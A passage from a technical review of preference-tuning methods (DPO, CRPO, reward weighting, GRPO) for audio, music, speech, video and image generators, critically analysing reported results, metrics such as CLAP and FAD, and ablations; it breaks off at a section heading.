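The human ratings cover 50 randomly chosen captions, with at least four raters per clip. If the difference between the two models varies across captions with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average difference is 0.14. The relevance gain of 0.30 is then about two standard errors above zero and probably real, but the quality gain of 0.18 could easily be chance.

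Tango 2 improved much less at putting events in order. On AudioTime, a benchmark for timing, the ordering error rate fell only from 88.2% to 87.0%. Most of the problem therefore remains, although Majumder and colleagues describe the timing results as a major enhancement. The error rate may include clips in which an event is missing.

Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, tested the order of events separately from whether any were missing. They used an audio-capable language model as the judge and scored order only for clips in which it found every event. With two events, Tango 2 got the order right 68.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TangoFlux reached 92.4% before any preference tuning, so a better base model made far more difference than these preference pairs could have.

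### The worse Fréchet audio distance

FAD compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real recordings. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, adapted it from FID, the equivalent measure for images. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the metric fits a Gaussian distribution to each set. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and generated clips,

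$$\text{FAD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term measures how far apart the means of the two sets are, and the second measures the difference in their spread. Suppose each clip yields a single number, the means are equal, and the standard deviations are 1 for the real clips and 0.5 for the generated ones. The distance is then $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$, so a loss of variety alone can raise it.

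Tango 2's FAD is worse than Tango's overall, and much worse on captions that describe a sequence of events:

| Captions | Tango FAD | Tango 2 FAD | Tango relevance | Tango 2 relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Temporal | 2.55 | 3.29 | 3.67 | 3.99 |
| Not temporal | 3.04 | 2.84 | 3.88 | 4.16 |
| Several events | 2.69 | 2.60 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| One event | 7.52 | 5.48 | 3.49 | 4.10 |

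FAD rose by 29% on temporal captions, but it fell on both single-event and multi-event captions. This is possible because the FAD of a whole set isn't the average of the FADs of its parts, but it is a reason not to read too much into small changes in FAD. The large gain in relevance on single-event captions is also weak evidence, because the averages imply that only about five of the 50 rated captions had a single event.

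How much a worse FAD matters depends on the network used to compute it. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared FAD scores from several networks with listeners' ratings. The correlation was below 0.1 for VGGish, the network in the original version of the metric, and above 0.5 for the best of the PANNs, a family of sound classifiers. Majumder and colleagues say they used a PANN, so the rise in FAD is hard to dismiss as noise from a bad metric. But AudioLDM2 has the best FAD in their comparison and the lowest human ratings.

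The other measures on temporal captions improved. KL divergence fell from 1.16 to 1.07, and the quality rating rose slightly, from 3.83 to 3.92. The clips therefore seem to contain more of the right sounds while resembling real recordings less as a group. They may have become less varied, or the sounds may be unnaturally clear and separate. Majumder and colleagues generated only one clip per caption, so they couldn't measure how much clips for the same caption vary.

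### Which pairs helped?

Majumder and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the dataset removed. The pair counts below follow from the sizes of the parts.

| Pairs used | Number | CLAP | Inception score | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tango) | 0 | 0.54 | 7.87 | 2.51 |
| Repeated sampling only | 5,729 | 0.54 | 8.06 | 2.64 |
| Rewritten captions only | 9,296 | 0.56 | 8.58 | 2.47 |
| All except reordered captions | 10,273 | 0.56 | 8.63 | 2.46 |
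| All except wrong content | 10,481 | 0.55 | 8.38 | 2.28 |
| All | 15,025 | 0.57 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Training only on pairs from repeated sampling didn't raise the CLAP score, even though CLAP had ranked those pairs. Majumder and colleagues conclude that the rewritten captions matter most. They may be right, but the CLAP and inception scores also rise roughly with the number of pairs, and more pairs mean more updates over a fixed number of epochs. Subsets of equal size would have made a fairer comparison.

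FAD follows a different pattern. It is worst with the full dataset, but three of the four smaller datasets give a better FAD than untuned Tango, so DPO doesn't inevitably raise it. The reordered pairs can't be the whole cause of the increase, because the version with the best FAD, 2.28, used all of them. Leaving them out raised the ordering error rate only from 0.87 to 0.88, so they also did little to teach ordering, which was their purpose.

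### CLAP as selector and judge

CLAP ranked the repeated samples, filtered every pair and scored the finished model. The rise in CLAP score from 0.54 to 0.57 therefore shows that training moved Tango towards clips with high CLAP scores, but it is much weaker evidence that listeners would find that the clips fit their captions better.

CLAP scores agree only loosely with human ratings of relevance. In *RELATE*, Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) collected relevance ratings for AudioCaps recordings and for clips from four generators, including Tango and Tango 2. The rank correlation between these ratings and CLAP scores was 0.35 for LAION's version of CLAP and 0.18 for Microsoft's. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings but screened listeners differently. They found a correlation of 0.28 overall for LAION's version, but only 0.178 on Tango's clips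 and 0.144 on Tango 2's.

If the correlation for Tango's clips also held among clips for one caption, the higher CLAP score would identify the clip that people find more relevant only about 56% of the time. The filter's minimum score difference should improve those odds. The correlation is 0.034 lower for Tango 2's clips, but the test used 2,405 clips from five sources, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It therefore doesn't show that DPO made the score less informative, although tuning against a score tends to have that effect.

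The design of Audio-alpaca limits the circularity in two ways. In 62% of the pairs, the losing clip was generated from a rewritten caption, so CLAP scores could exclude a pair but didn't determine which clip won. As with Syn-Pic, the clips were also fixed before training, so training couldn't reinforce new clips that CLAP overrates. That risk is greater in *TangoFlux* (2024), which uses CLAP as a "proxy reward model" to rank new samples in every round.

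The human ratings show that Tango 2's improvement is more than an artefact of CLAP, because the raters didn't use CLAP scores. But the ratings cover only the finished model and the ablations have only automatic scores, so the ratings don't show whether choosing pairs with CLAP was a good idea.

Kuan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing preference pairs for TangoFlux, keeping the DPO training the same. In one, the clips with the highest and lowest CLAP scores became the winner and loser. In the other, an audio language model checked whether each event was present and whether the events were in the right order. The winner had to pass every check, and the loser had to fail at least one.

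| Pairs used to tune TangoFlux | CLAP score | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 3.39 |
| Chosen by CLAP | 0.379 | 3.55 |
| Chosen by the audio language model | 0.375 | 4.28 |

Listeners rated the two tuned models 0.73 points apart, while the CLAP score ranked them in the wrong order. Only three people rated 50 samples, but the gap is large. Pairs chosen by CLAP are easy to produce and may help a little, but training on them forgoes most of the improvement that DPO could deliver on the same model.

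### BATON: yes-or-no labels from people

Liao and colleagues used human annotators instead. GPT-4 wrote 962 captions that combined two or three common sounds, and Tango generated five clips for each. Annotators reviewed 2,763 of the clips, marking each as matching its caption or not, or skipping it. The clips matched 56% of the time for captions that tested whether all the sounds were present, and 38% of the time for captions that tested their order.

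These labels trained a reward model, which takes the embeddings of a caption and a clip from CLAP's encoders and predicts a score $r$ between 0 and 1. Tuning then used all 4,810 clips, with human labels for some and predicted scores for the rest:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(c, x_0)\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2\big] + 0.5\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{AudioCaps}}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2$$

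The first term is reward-weighted fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. Since most scores are close to 0 or 1, it behaves much like ordinary training on only the high-scoring clips. The second term keeps the model close to real recordings, as does the reference data that slows collapse in repeated retraining.

The paper's derivation of the weighted loss starts from the product $e^{r} p_\theta$, whose logarithm is $r + \log p_\theta$, but mistakenly continues with $r \log p_\theta$. Using the correct logarithm would give every clip the same weight. The loss still makes sense, because weighting by $r$ has the effect that Fan and colleagues proved for reward-weighted training.

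Liao and colleagues tested the result on AudioCaps captions, with 40 people rating the clips from 1 to 5.

| Test and model | CLAP score | FAD | Quality | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sounds, Tango | 33.0% | 2.81 | 4.05 | 3.70 |
| Two sounds, BATON | 35.3% | 3.02 | 4.55 | 4.42 |
| Three sounds in order, Tango | 35.9% | 4.02 | 4.15 | 3.83 |
| Three sounds in order, BATON | 41.9% | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.41 |

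BATON's gains in fit, 0.72 and 0.58, are about twice Tango 2's gain in relevance, but the two studies used different captions and raters. Majumder and colleagues didn't compare the two models directly because BATON's data and code weren't available.

The labels clearly mattered, because training on the same clips without weights raised the CLAP score on the three-sound test only to 37.5%, compared with 41.9% for BATON. Liao and colleagues also used CLAP in both the reward model and the evaluation. They chose its text encoder over FLAN-T5 for the reward model because the tuned generator then had a CLAP score of 41.9% instead of 40.9%.

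BATON's FAD also got worse on both tests, although its loss never pushes the model away from any output. Ordinary training on AudioCaps and the human-labelled clips, ignoring the labels, raised FAD from 4.02 to 4.49 on the three-sound test. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from training Tango on its own output, which Tango 2 also does.

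## TangoFlux: ranking and DPO combined

Tango 2 learned from one fixed set of pairs, which Tango had generated before tuning began. In *TangoFlux*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues instead generate new pairs from the current model in every round. Their method, CLAP-ranked preference optimisation (CRPO), takes its sampling loop from RAFT and most of its loss from DPO.

TangoFlux is a flow-matching model with 515 million parameters that generates up to 30 seconds of sound in 3.7 seconds on one A40 graphics card. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 captioned clips from WavCaps, a public collection, and then on 45,000 from AudioCaps. The result, TangoFlux-base, is the starting point for CRPO.

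### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 captions at random from the AudioCaps training set.
2. Generate five clips for each caption with the current model.
3. Score the clips with CLAP. The highest-scoring clip for each caption becomes the winner, the lowest becomes the loser, and the other three drop out.
4. Train on the 20,000 pairs for eight epochs, then start again with the updated model.

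Without the losers, this would be RAFT with $K = 5$. DPO adds the frozen reference model and the training against the loser. The reference is the model from the start of the round, so over several rounds the trained model can keep moving further from TangoFlux-base, as it can in RAFT.

Pairing the best and worst clips also makes the preference labels more reliable. If the scores for a caption are normally distributed, the best and worst of five differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, about twice the gap between two random clips. This makes the scorer's random errors less likely to change which clip is labelled the winner, though its consistent biases still can.

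CRPO also inherits RAFT's sampling cost. A round needs 100,000 clips, which would take one A40 about 100 hours at 3.7 seconds each.

### The winner's own loss

Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the flow-matching loss on one noisy copy of a clip and $m$ for the Diffusion-DPO margin, now computed from velocity errors. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CRPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\beta\, m) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell_\theta(x^w)$$

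The second term is the loss that RAFT applies to its kept samples, so CRPO's loss is the sum of the DPO and RAFT losses. Hung and colleagues added the second term because the margin can widen while the model gets worse at both the winning and losing clips. They wanted to stop the winner's loss from rising and keep the model's output close to its good samples.

The extra term slowed the rise in loss but didn't stop it. In a test on fixed pairs from TangoFlux-base, the losses on both winners and losers rose every round, with or without the term. The rise accelerated after the third round without the term and was steadier with it. The CLAP score was also higher with the term, while two other audio metrics stayed about the same.

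The relative sizes of the terms may explain why the effect is limited. In the gradient, the loser's weight is $\beta$ times the pull (one minus the sigmoid), and the winner's weight is that plus 1. The values in the table are for an assumed $\beta$ of 2000, as in Tango 2.

| Margin | Pull | Winner's weight | Loser's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| −0.0023 | 0.01 | 21 | 20 |
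| −0.0035 | 0.001 | 3 | 2 |

At the start of a round, the extra term makes almost no difference. It matters only for pairs whose margin is already wide, where it keeps lowering the winner's loss after the DPO gradient has nearly vanished. A developer who wants protection to begin with the first update would need to give the term a much larger weight, or limit the loser's gradient directly, as Diffusion-SDPO does.

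### Fresh pairs against a fixed set

Hung and colleagues also compared five rounds of CRPO, which uses new pairs each round, with five rounds on one fixed set of pairs. On the fixed set, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell. By the end, both the CLAP score and the KL divergence from the real recordings' labels were worse than after the first round. With CRPO, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round, and the KL divergence tended to fall throughout. They stopped training after five rounds because the results had levelled off.

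The TangoFlux paper suggests reward over-optimisation as the cause of the decline. But the proxy score, CLAP, fell too, so overfitting to the 20,000 pairs fits the results better. By the fifth round, the model had trained on each pair 40 times.

Each CRPO round draws new captions as well as new clips, so the comparison changes two things at once. Five random draws of 20,000 from 45,000 captions cover about 42,600 of them, more than twice as many as the fixed set, so some of the advantage may come from the wider range of captions. Generating new clips for the same 20,000 captions each round would show how much comes from using the current model's own output.

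CRPO is also less online than policy-gradient methods, because it trains on each set of pairs for about 3,300 updates before the model generates new ones. Keeping sampling and training as separate jobs makes it easy to run, but the last updates of each round use clips from an outdated version of the model.

### CRPO's pairs against Audio-alpaca and BATON

To test the data separately, Hung and colleagues tuned TangoFlux-base for one round on each of three datasets. They turned BATON's yes-or-no labels into pairs by matching accepted clips with rejected ones for the same caption. Fréchet distance here uses the same formula as FAD but a different audio network.

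| Training | Fréchet distance | KL | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TangoFlux-base) | 80.2 | 1.22 | 0.431 |
| One round, BATON | 80.5 | 1.20 | 0.437 |
| One round, Audio-alpaca | 80.0 | 1.20 | 0.448 |
| One round, CRPO pairs | 79.1 | 1.18 | 0.453 |
| Full CRPO training | 75.1 | 1.15 | 0.480 |

CRPO's pairs give the best results on all three measures, but their lead over Audio-alpaca is small. Audio-alpaca produces about three quarters of the CLAP score gain that CRPO's pairs do, even though its clips come from a different, older model. Repeating the process matters more, since more than half of the total CLAP gain comes after the first round.

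The CLAP column is biased against BATON because CLAP helped select the pairs in the other two datasets, whereas people labelled BATON's. CRPO also has more pairs than either of the other datasets.

Full training also improved TangoFlux's Fréchet distance, whereas Tango 2's FAD got worse. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the fresh pairs, the winner term or the stronger base model caused this difference.

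### Testing CLAP as a judge

Hung and colleagues used a best-of-N test to justify CLAP as the reward model. They generated up to 15 clips per caption with each finished model, selected the one with the highest CLAP score, and evaluated the selected clips.

| Clips per caption | TangoFlux CLAP | TangoFlux KL | TangoFlux Fréchet distance | Tango 2 CLAP | Tango 2 KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 1.15 | 75.0 | 0.447 | 1.11 |
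| 5 | 0.494 | 1.14 | 74.3 | 0.467 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 1.08 | 75.8 | 0.474 | 1.08 |
| 15 | 0.502 | 1.11 | 75.1 | 0.473 | 1.06 |

Selection and evaluation use different checkpoints, but both come from LAION's CLAP project. Their names (630k-audioset-best and 630k-audioset-fusion-best) also suggest the same training data, so they probably share many errors. If their scores mostly agree, picking the sample that scores highest on the first checkpoint will also raise the score on the second. TangoFlux's gains of 0.014, 0.019 and 0.022 closely follow the curve for the best of 5, 10 and 15 draws from a normal distribution. This shows that the two checkpoints' scores agree, but not that either set of scores matches listeners' judgements.

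The KL divergence is a more independent check because it comes from a separate audio classifier. It improves with selection for both models, though not steadily, so selecting by CLAP score does find some clips with more of the right sounds. Hung and colleagues also conclude that selection doesn't reduce diversity, but KL divergence compares clips one at a time, so it can't measure diversity. None of these measures tests the order of events, which CLAP scores reflect poorly.

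### Listening tests

The human evaluation used 50 difficult captions that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. Each caption described three to six events. At least four annotators rated each clip from 0 to 100. The scores below are standardised for each annotator, so 0 is that person's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Model | Quality | Relevance | Quality Elo | Relevance Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
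| AudioLDM2 | −0.30 | −0.49 | 1,236 | 1,196 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.07 | −0.36 | 1,444 | 1,268 |
| Tango 2 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 1,419 | 1,507 |
| TangoFlux | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1,501 | 1,628 |

TangoFlux leads on both measures, but the size of its lead is less certain. Its relevance score is 121 Elo points above Tango 2's, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons between the two. But its average rank for relevance was 1.1 out of four models, which would mean losing to Tango 2 at most 10% of the time.

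The test doesn't include TangoFlux-base, so it can't show how much of the lead comes from CRPO. In Kuan and colleagues' listening test, CLAP-selected pairs raised TangoFlux's relevance only slightly, which suggests that much of the lead comes from the base model.

### Music with several reward models

Musicians also care about rhythm and sound quality, which CLAP doesn't measure. *MR-FlowDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tuned two flow-matching music models with DPO, using three automatic scores: CLAP, predicted production quality, and a consistency score from a network trained on music. The team generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 captions. A winner had to beat its loser clearly on one score and by a smaller margin on the other two. This produced 90,000 fixed pairs.

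During training, they also added the winner's three scores to the text prompt, and at generation time they used the prompt to request exceptionally high scores. The table shows results for the smaller, 400-million-parameter model on MusicCaps, a set of captioned music clips. Tempo variation is the standard deviation of the beats per minute across short sections of a clip.

| Version | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP | Tempo variation | FAD |
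|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.08 | 6.50 | 0.29 | 9.09 | 2.70 |
| Winners only | 6.91 | 6.13 | 0.30 | 10.14 | 3.38 |
| Pretrained with score prompts, no DPO | 8.25 | 7.08 | 0.27 | 8.67 | 8.73 |
| MR-FlowDPO | 8.10 | 7.18 | 0.28 | 7.57 | 6.47 |

Listeners compared clips from MR-FlowDPO and the untuned model for 100 captions. Overall, MR-FlowDPO's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with an uncertainty of 12 points. Its margin for matching the text was 24 points, although its CLAP score had fallen slightly.

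Fine-tuning on only the winning samples lowered the automatic scores for the music's steadiness and enjoyment, so the losing samples seem to matter here. The score prompts complicate this comparison because they raise production quality even without DPO.

FAD more than doubled under MR-FlowDPO, but it rose even further in the model that used only score prompts, so pushing the model away from losing samples can't fully explain the increase. Prompting for very high scores may move the music away from typical recordings, partly because real recordings are often less polished.

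When Ziv and colleagues built pairs from CLAP scores alone, tempo variation on their own test set rose from 7.77 to 8.40. Adding the other two scores lowered it to 6.00. They found that silence and noise could get very high consistency scores, so they excluded clips that scored above a maximum. Without that limit, DPO could have trained the model to produce silence.

### When fixed pairs barely change the model

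Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, got much less from fixed pairs. They used audio-language models to grade clips on seven qualities such as rhythm, structure and match to the prompt. They then tuned ACE-Step, a flow-matching music generator with 3.5 billion parameters, using either DPO on fixed pairs or DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT is an online method that uses flow-matching losses to train the model towards its above-average clips and away from its below-average ones.

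With Qwen3-Omni as the grader, DPO raised a separate audio-quality score by 0.014 from a base of about 6.3, while DiffusionNFT raised it by 0.418. The gains in CLAP score and predicted song quality were two to three times larger with DiffusionNFT than with DPO.

This doesn't show that fixed pairs are too weak for music, since MR-FlowDPO achieved large changes with them. The DPO run used only 3,339 pairs and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for DiffusionNFT. Wang, Yang and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and say they can't tell from their experiment which difference caused the gap.

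DiffusionNFT also made it easier to exploit a poor grader. When Music Flamingo, another audio-language model, graded all seven qualities in one request, it gave them the same score on more than 98% of clips. Training on those grades raised the grader's scores for every quality but lowered all three independent scores, with audio quality falling by about 15%. With Qwen2-Audio as the grader, predicted song quality rose sharply but the CLAP score fell by a quarter to a third, suggesting that the music had become more polished but less faithful to the prompt.

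In a small listening test, people preferred the best model to the untuned one in 36 of 52 comparisons. The 95% interval for this preference rate is 48% to 89%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

### Policy gradients for sound effects and speech

Recent work on sound effects and speech has also returned to policy gradients, usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates a group of clips for each prompt and compares each clip's reward with the group's average. It then makes the sampling steps that produced the better clips more likely and those that produced the worse clips less likely. Flow-matching models normally sample deterministically, so a version called Flow-GRPO adds noise in a way that preserves the distribution of samples at each noise level.

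Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonate*, applied it to a text-to-audio model with 470 million parameters. Their reward was the probability that Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, gave to "yes" when asked whether a clip contained the described events. The event score in the table comes from asking the newer Qwen3-Omni the same question.

| Tuning of Resonate | CLAP | Event score | Production quality |
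|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 0.462 | 0.676 | 5.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on AudioCaps | 0.461 | 0.675 | 5.76 |
| GRPO with CLAP reward | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.06 |
| GRPO with Qwen2.5-Omni reward | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.06 |

GRPO clearly beats DPO here, even with CLAP as the reward, so the better judge can't explain the whole gap. Evaluating with a newer model from the same family has the same weakness as TangoFlux's use of two CLAP checkpoints, so the human ratings are more informative. Ten experts, who rated only ten clips per model, gave GRPO's clips 3.86 for quality and 3.83 for relevance, compared with 3.44 and 3.37 for the untuned model and 3.51 and 3.66 for TangoFlux.

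Li, Liu and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on AudioCaps lowered production quality, which they attribute to the dataset's often noisy recordings. They also report that too much sampling noise under GRPO lowered the event score and made reward hacking more likely.

For speech, *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tuned two systems that copy a voice from a short recording. It combined rewards for similarity to the speaker, correct words and predicted sound quality, because training on a single reward often improved that reward but made the others worse.

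On F5-TTS, which uses flow matching for the whole task, the error rate fell from 1.81% to 1.55% on standard Chinese sentences and from 9.00% to 7.86% on difficult sentences. Speaker similarity, measured by a network not used in the reward, rose from 0.760 to 0.777. In the other system, CosyVoice 3.0, a language model largely determines the words before the flow-matching part adds the voice. GRPO trained only the flow-matching part, and similarity rose from 0.777 to 0.804.

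Listeners preferred the tuned versions of both systems in English and Chinese. But CosyVoice became slightly less accurate in several languages that weren't part of the tuning. Its error rate rose from 10.66% to 11.69% in French and from 7.84% to 8.29% in Russian, even though the voices in both languages became more similar to the originals.

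## Both methods on the same generator

Measuring what the rejected sample adds requires tuning the same generator on the same data with and without it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, using a flow-matching video model with one billion parameters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, reward-weighted fine-tuning (Flow-RWR) and DPO (Flow-DPO). Reward weighting predates DPO and goes back to a 2007 method for controlling robots. Black and colleagues' 2023 paper on DDPO came too early to compare reward weighting with Diffusion-DPO.

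### One video model, one reward model

Twelve video generators made 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. The clips formed 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different generators. Hired annotators compared the clips in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, and could call a tie on any of the three criteria.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, VideoReward, on these verdicts, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes a tie as a third outcome. The plain formula had often given large score gaps to pairs that people considered equal. At their setting, the extended formula gives two clips with equal scores a two-thirds chance of a tie. On a separate benchmark, VideoReward agreed with people's overall verdict on 73.6% of the pairs that weren't ties.

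For the tuning experiments, VideoReward relabelled the training pairs by the average of its three scores, and it also scored the results. This fairly tests which method best raises a given score, but it doesn't show which method's videos people would prefer. All three methods used LoRA, the same learning rate and a single pass through the data.

The table shows how often VideoReward scored the tuned model's clip above the untuned model's on VideoGen-Eval, a public set of prompts. The last column is the total score on VBench, which doesn't use VideoReward.

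| Tuning | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.19 |
| Winners only | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, derived weights | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant weight | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.41 |

DPO with a constant weight is the only method that improves all three qualities, and the only one that doesn't lower the VBench score. The VBench gain is small, but it is the better evidence because VBench doesn't use VideoReward. Across three sets of prompts, this version beats each of the other two methods in eight of nine comparisons. The exception is motion on the set with complex content, where DPO wins 71% of the time and reward weighting 79%. The published percentages suggest that this set has only about 71 prompts, so the gap is about six videos.

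Human raters compared the DPO-tuned model only with the untuned one. Liu, Liu and colleagues say the human verdicts confirm the automatic ones, but the human verdicts don't show how DPO compares with the other two methods.

Too much DPO training also made the videos significantly worse, even while some scores improved. Tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA could degrade the model or make it collapse. For future work, Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest adding supervised training on high-quality data to the DPO stage, which is close to what CRPO does with its winner term.

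### Why the derived weights failed

The two DPO rows differ only in how strongly each noise level counts. In flow matching, the squared error in the noise equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. Rewriting the Diffusion-DPO loss in terms of velocities therefore replaces $\beta$ with

$$\beta_t = \beta\,(1-t)^2$$

At $t = 0.9$, where the clip is mostly noise, $\beta_t$ is 1% of $\beta$. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model almost disappears there, so the model overfits at high noise levels and exploits the reward model. They suspect the same weighting explains why an earlier attempt at DPO for flow matching left the model worse than it was before tuning.

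A second reason may be that $\beta_t$ also multiplies the gradient. For equal velocity errors, a pair at $t = 0.9$ initially contributes a hundredth as much gradient as one at $t = 0$. Early training would then concentrate on fine detail and neglect the noisy steps that determine a scene's content. This is consistent with the scores, in which visual quality rises and text match falls sharply. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but a constant $\beta$ gave better text match at every value tested.

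### A target or a direction

Flow-RWR did about as well as training on the winners. Fan and colleagues' theorem on reward weighting helps explain why. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, weights of $e^r$ raise the average reward of the training data by $\sigma^2$, while keeping the better clip of each random pair raises it by $0.56\,\sigma$. VideoReward averages three separately normalised scores. If the three are unrelated, $\sigma$ is about 0.58 and both methods raise the average reward by about 0.33. If they always agree, $\sigma$ is 1, so weighting raises the average by 1 and selection raises it by 0.56. In either case, both methods train the model towards a somewhat better version of the same data.

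That collection came from twelve other generators, but the formula behind Flow-RWR assumes samples from the reference model. The experiment therefore doesn't test RAFT or the online reward weighting that worked well for Fan and colleagues.

Given the same pairs, DPO learns from the difference between the winner and the loser. Suppose a single number describes an output, higher is better, and a pair has a winner at 0.6 and a loser at 0.4. Under squared error, the pull towards the winner is $0.6 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current value. DPO subtracts the pull towards the loser, which leaves $(0.6 - p) - (0.4 - p) = 0.2$ for any $p$ (ignoring the sigmoid factor).

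| Model's current level | Pull from the winner alone | Pull under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

A model whose outputs are much worse than the training data learns faster from the winner of each pair alone. A model whose outputs are already better than the data gets worse by imitating the winner, but it can still improve under DPO, which learns from the difference between winner and loser. DPO also keeps pushing the model along that difference with no particular stopping point, which is the overshooting that Meng and colleagues describe.

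Real networks are more complicated, but tests of image models are consistent with this explanation. *ToPO* (2026) compared released versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Measure | SD 1.5, winners only | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, winners only | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.18 | 20.95 | 21.48 | 22.26 |
| HPSv2 | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.283 | 0.301 |
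| ImageReward | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Aesthetics | 5.35 | 5.34 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| CLIP | 28.06 | 27.60 | 28.53 | 29.02 |

Winners-only training is ahead on all five measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and behind on all five for SDXL, the same reversal as in Fu and colleagues' tests. The first and third columns are also nearly the same, which means that two generators of very different strength reached about the same level after imitating the same winners, as one would expect if the winners act as a target. In Fu and colleagues' table the two models also moved closer together, though a gap remained. The exact differences between columns mean little because the released versions didn't all receive the same amount of training.

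### Diffusion-DRO: losers without labels

A rejected sample doesn't have to come from a labelled pair. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, propose Diffusion-DRO (denoising ranking optimisation), which needs only good examples and treats the model's own output as the loser. Let $x^+$ be a good example and $x^-$ a sample from a recent frozen copy of the model. Without its threshold, the loss is

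$$L(\theta) = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x^+_t, t, c) - \epsilon\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x^-_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x^-_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second pushes the model's predictions away from the copy's on the copy's own samples. After a set number of updates, the current model replaces the copy. The two are then identical, so the push vanishes and the next update comes from the good example alone. Once that update has moved the model, the second term pushes it further from the copy. The second term therefore acts a little like momentum, amplifying changes that fine-tuning has started.

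The second term could grow without limit, like the loser's term in Diffusion-DPO. Wu, Ruan and colleagues therefore stop training on an example once its margin relative to the original model passes a threshold. The loss has no sigmoid, so all examples below the threshold count equally.

The Diffusion-DRO experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 500 Pick-a-Pic images that HPSv2 scored highest. Diffusion-DRO doesn't need preference pairs itself, but it still relies indirectly on human comparisons because HPSv2 was trained on them. The table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which Diffusion-DRO's image outscored the other model's.

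| Diffusion-DRO against | PickScore | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 87.8 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 88.6 |
| Released Diffusion-DPO | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the same 500 images | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| That fine-tuning, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

The third row is the most relevant here because both models learned from the same good images, so Diffusion-DRO's advantage comes from the self-generated losers and the threshold. When Wu, Ruan and colleagues varied the number of images, Diffusion-DRO stayed ahead on PickScore, aesthetics and ImageReward. However, its CLIP scores show that it matches prompts slightly worse than the untuned model and clearly worse than the released Diffusion-DPO.

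The last two rows also suggest that DPO can improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. Diffusion-DRO beats the fine-tuned model less often after DPO has been applied to it, on all four scores and again on a second set of prompts. But another method, SPO, which compares candidates drawn from the current model, did much worse when it started from the fine-tuned model than from the original. Wu, Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the candidates being too similar after fine-tuning.

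In a user study, people chose Diffusion-DRO's images over the untuned model's 75% of the time, and over those of a model fine-tuned and then trained with DPO 57% of the time. The study didn't include the model that was only fine-tuned, so the evidence that self-generated losers help comes from automatic scores.

### What the loser costs

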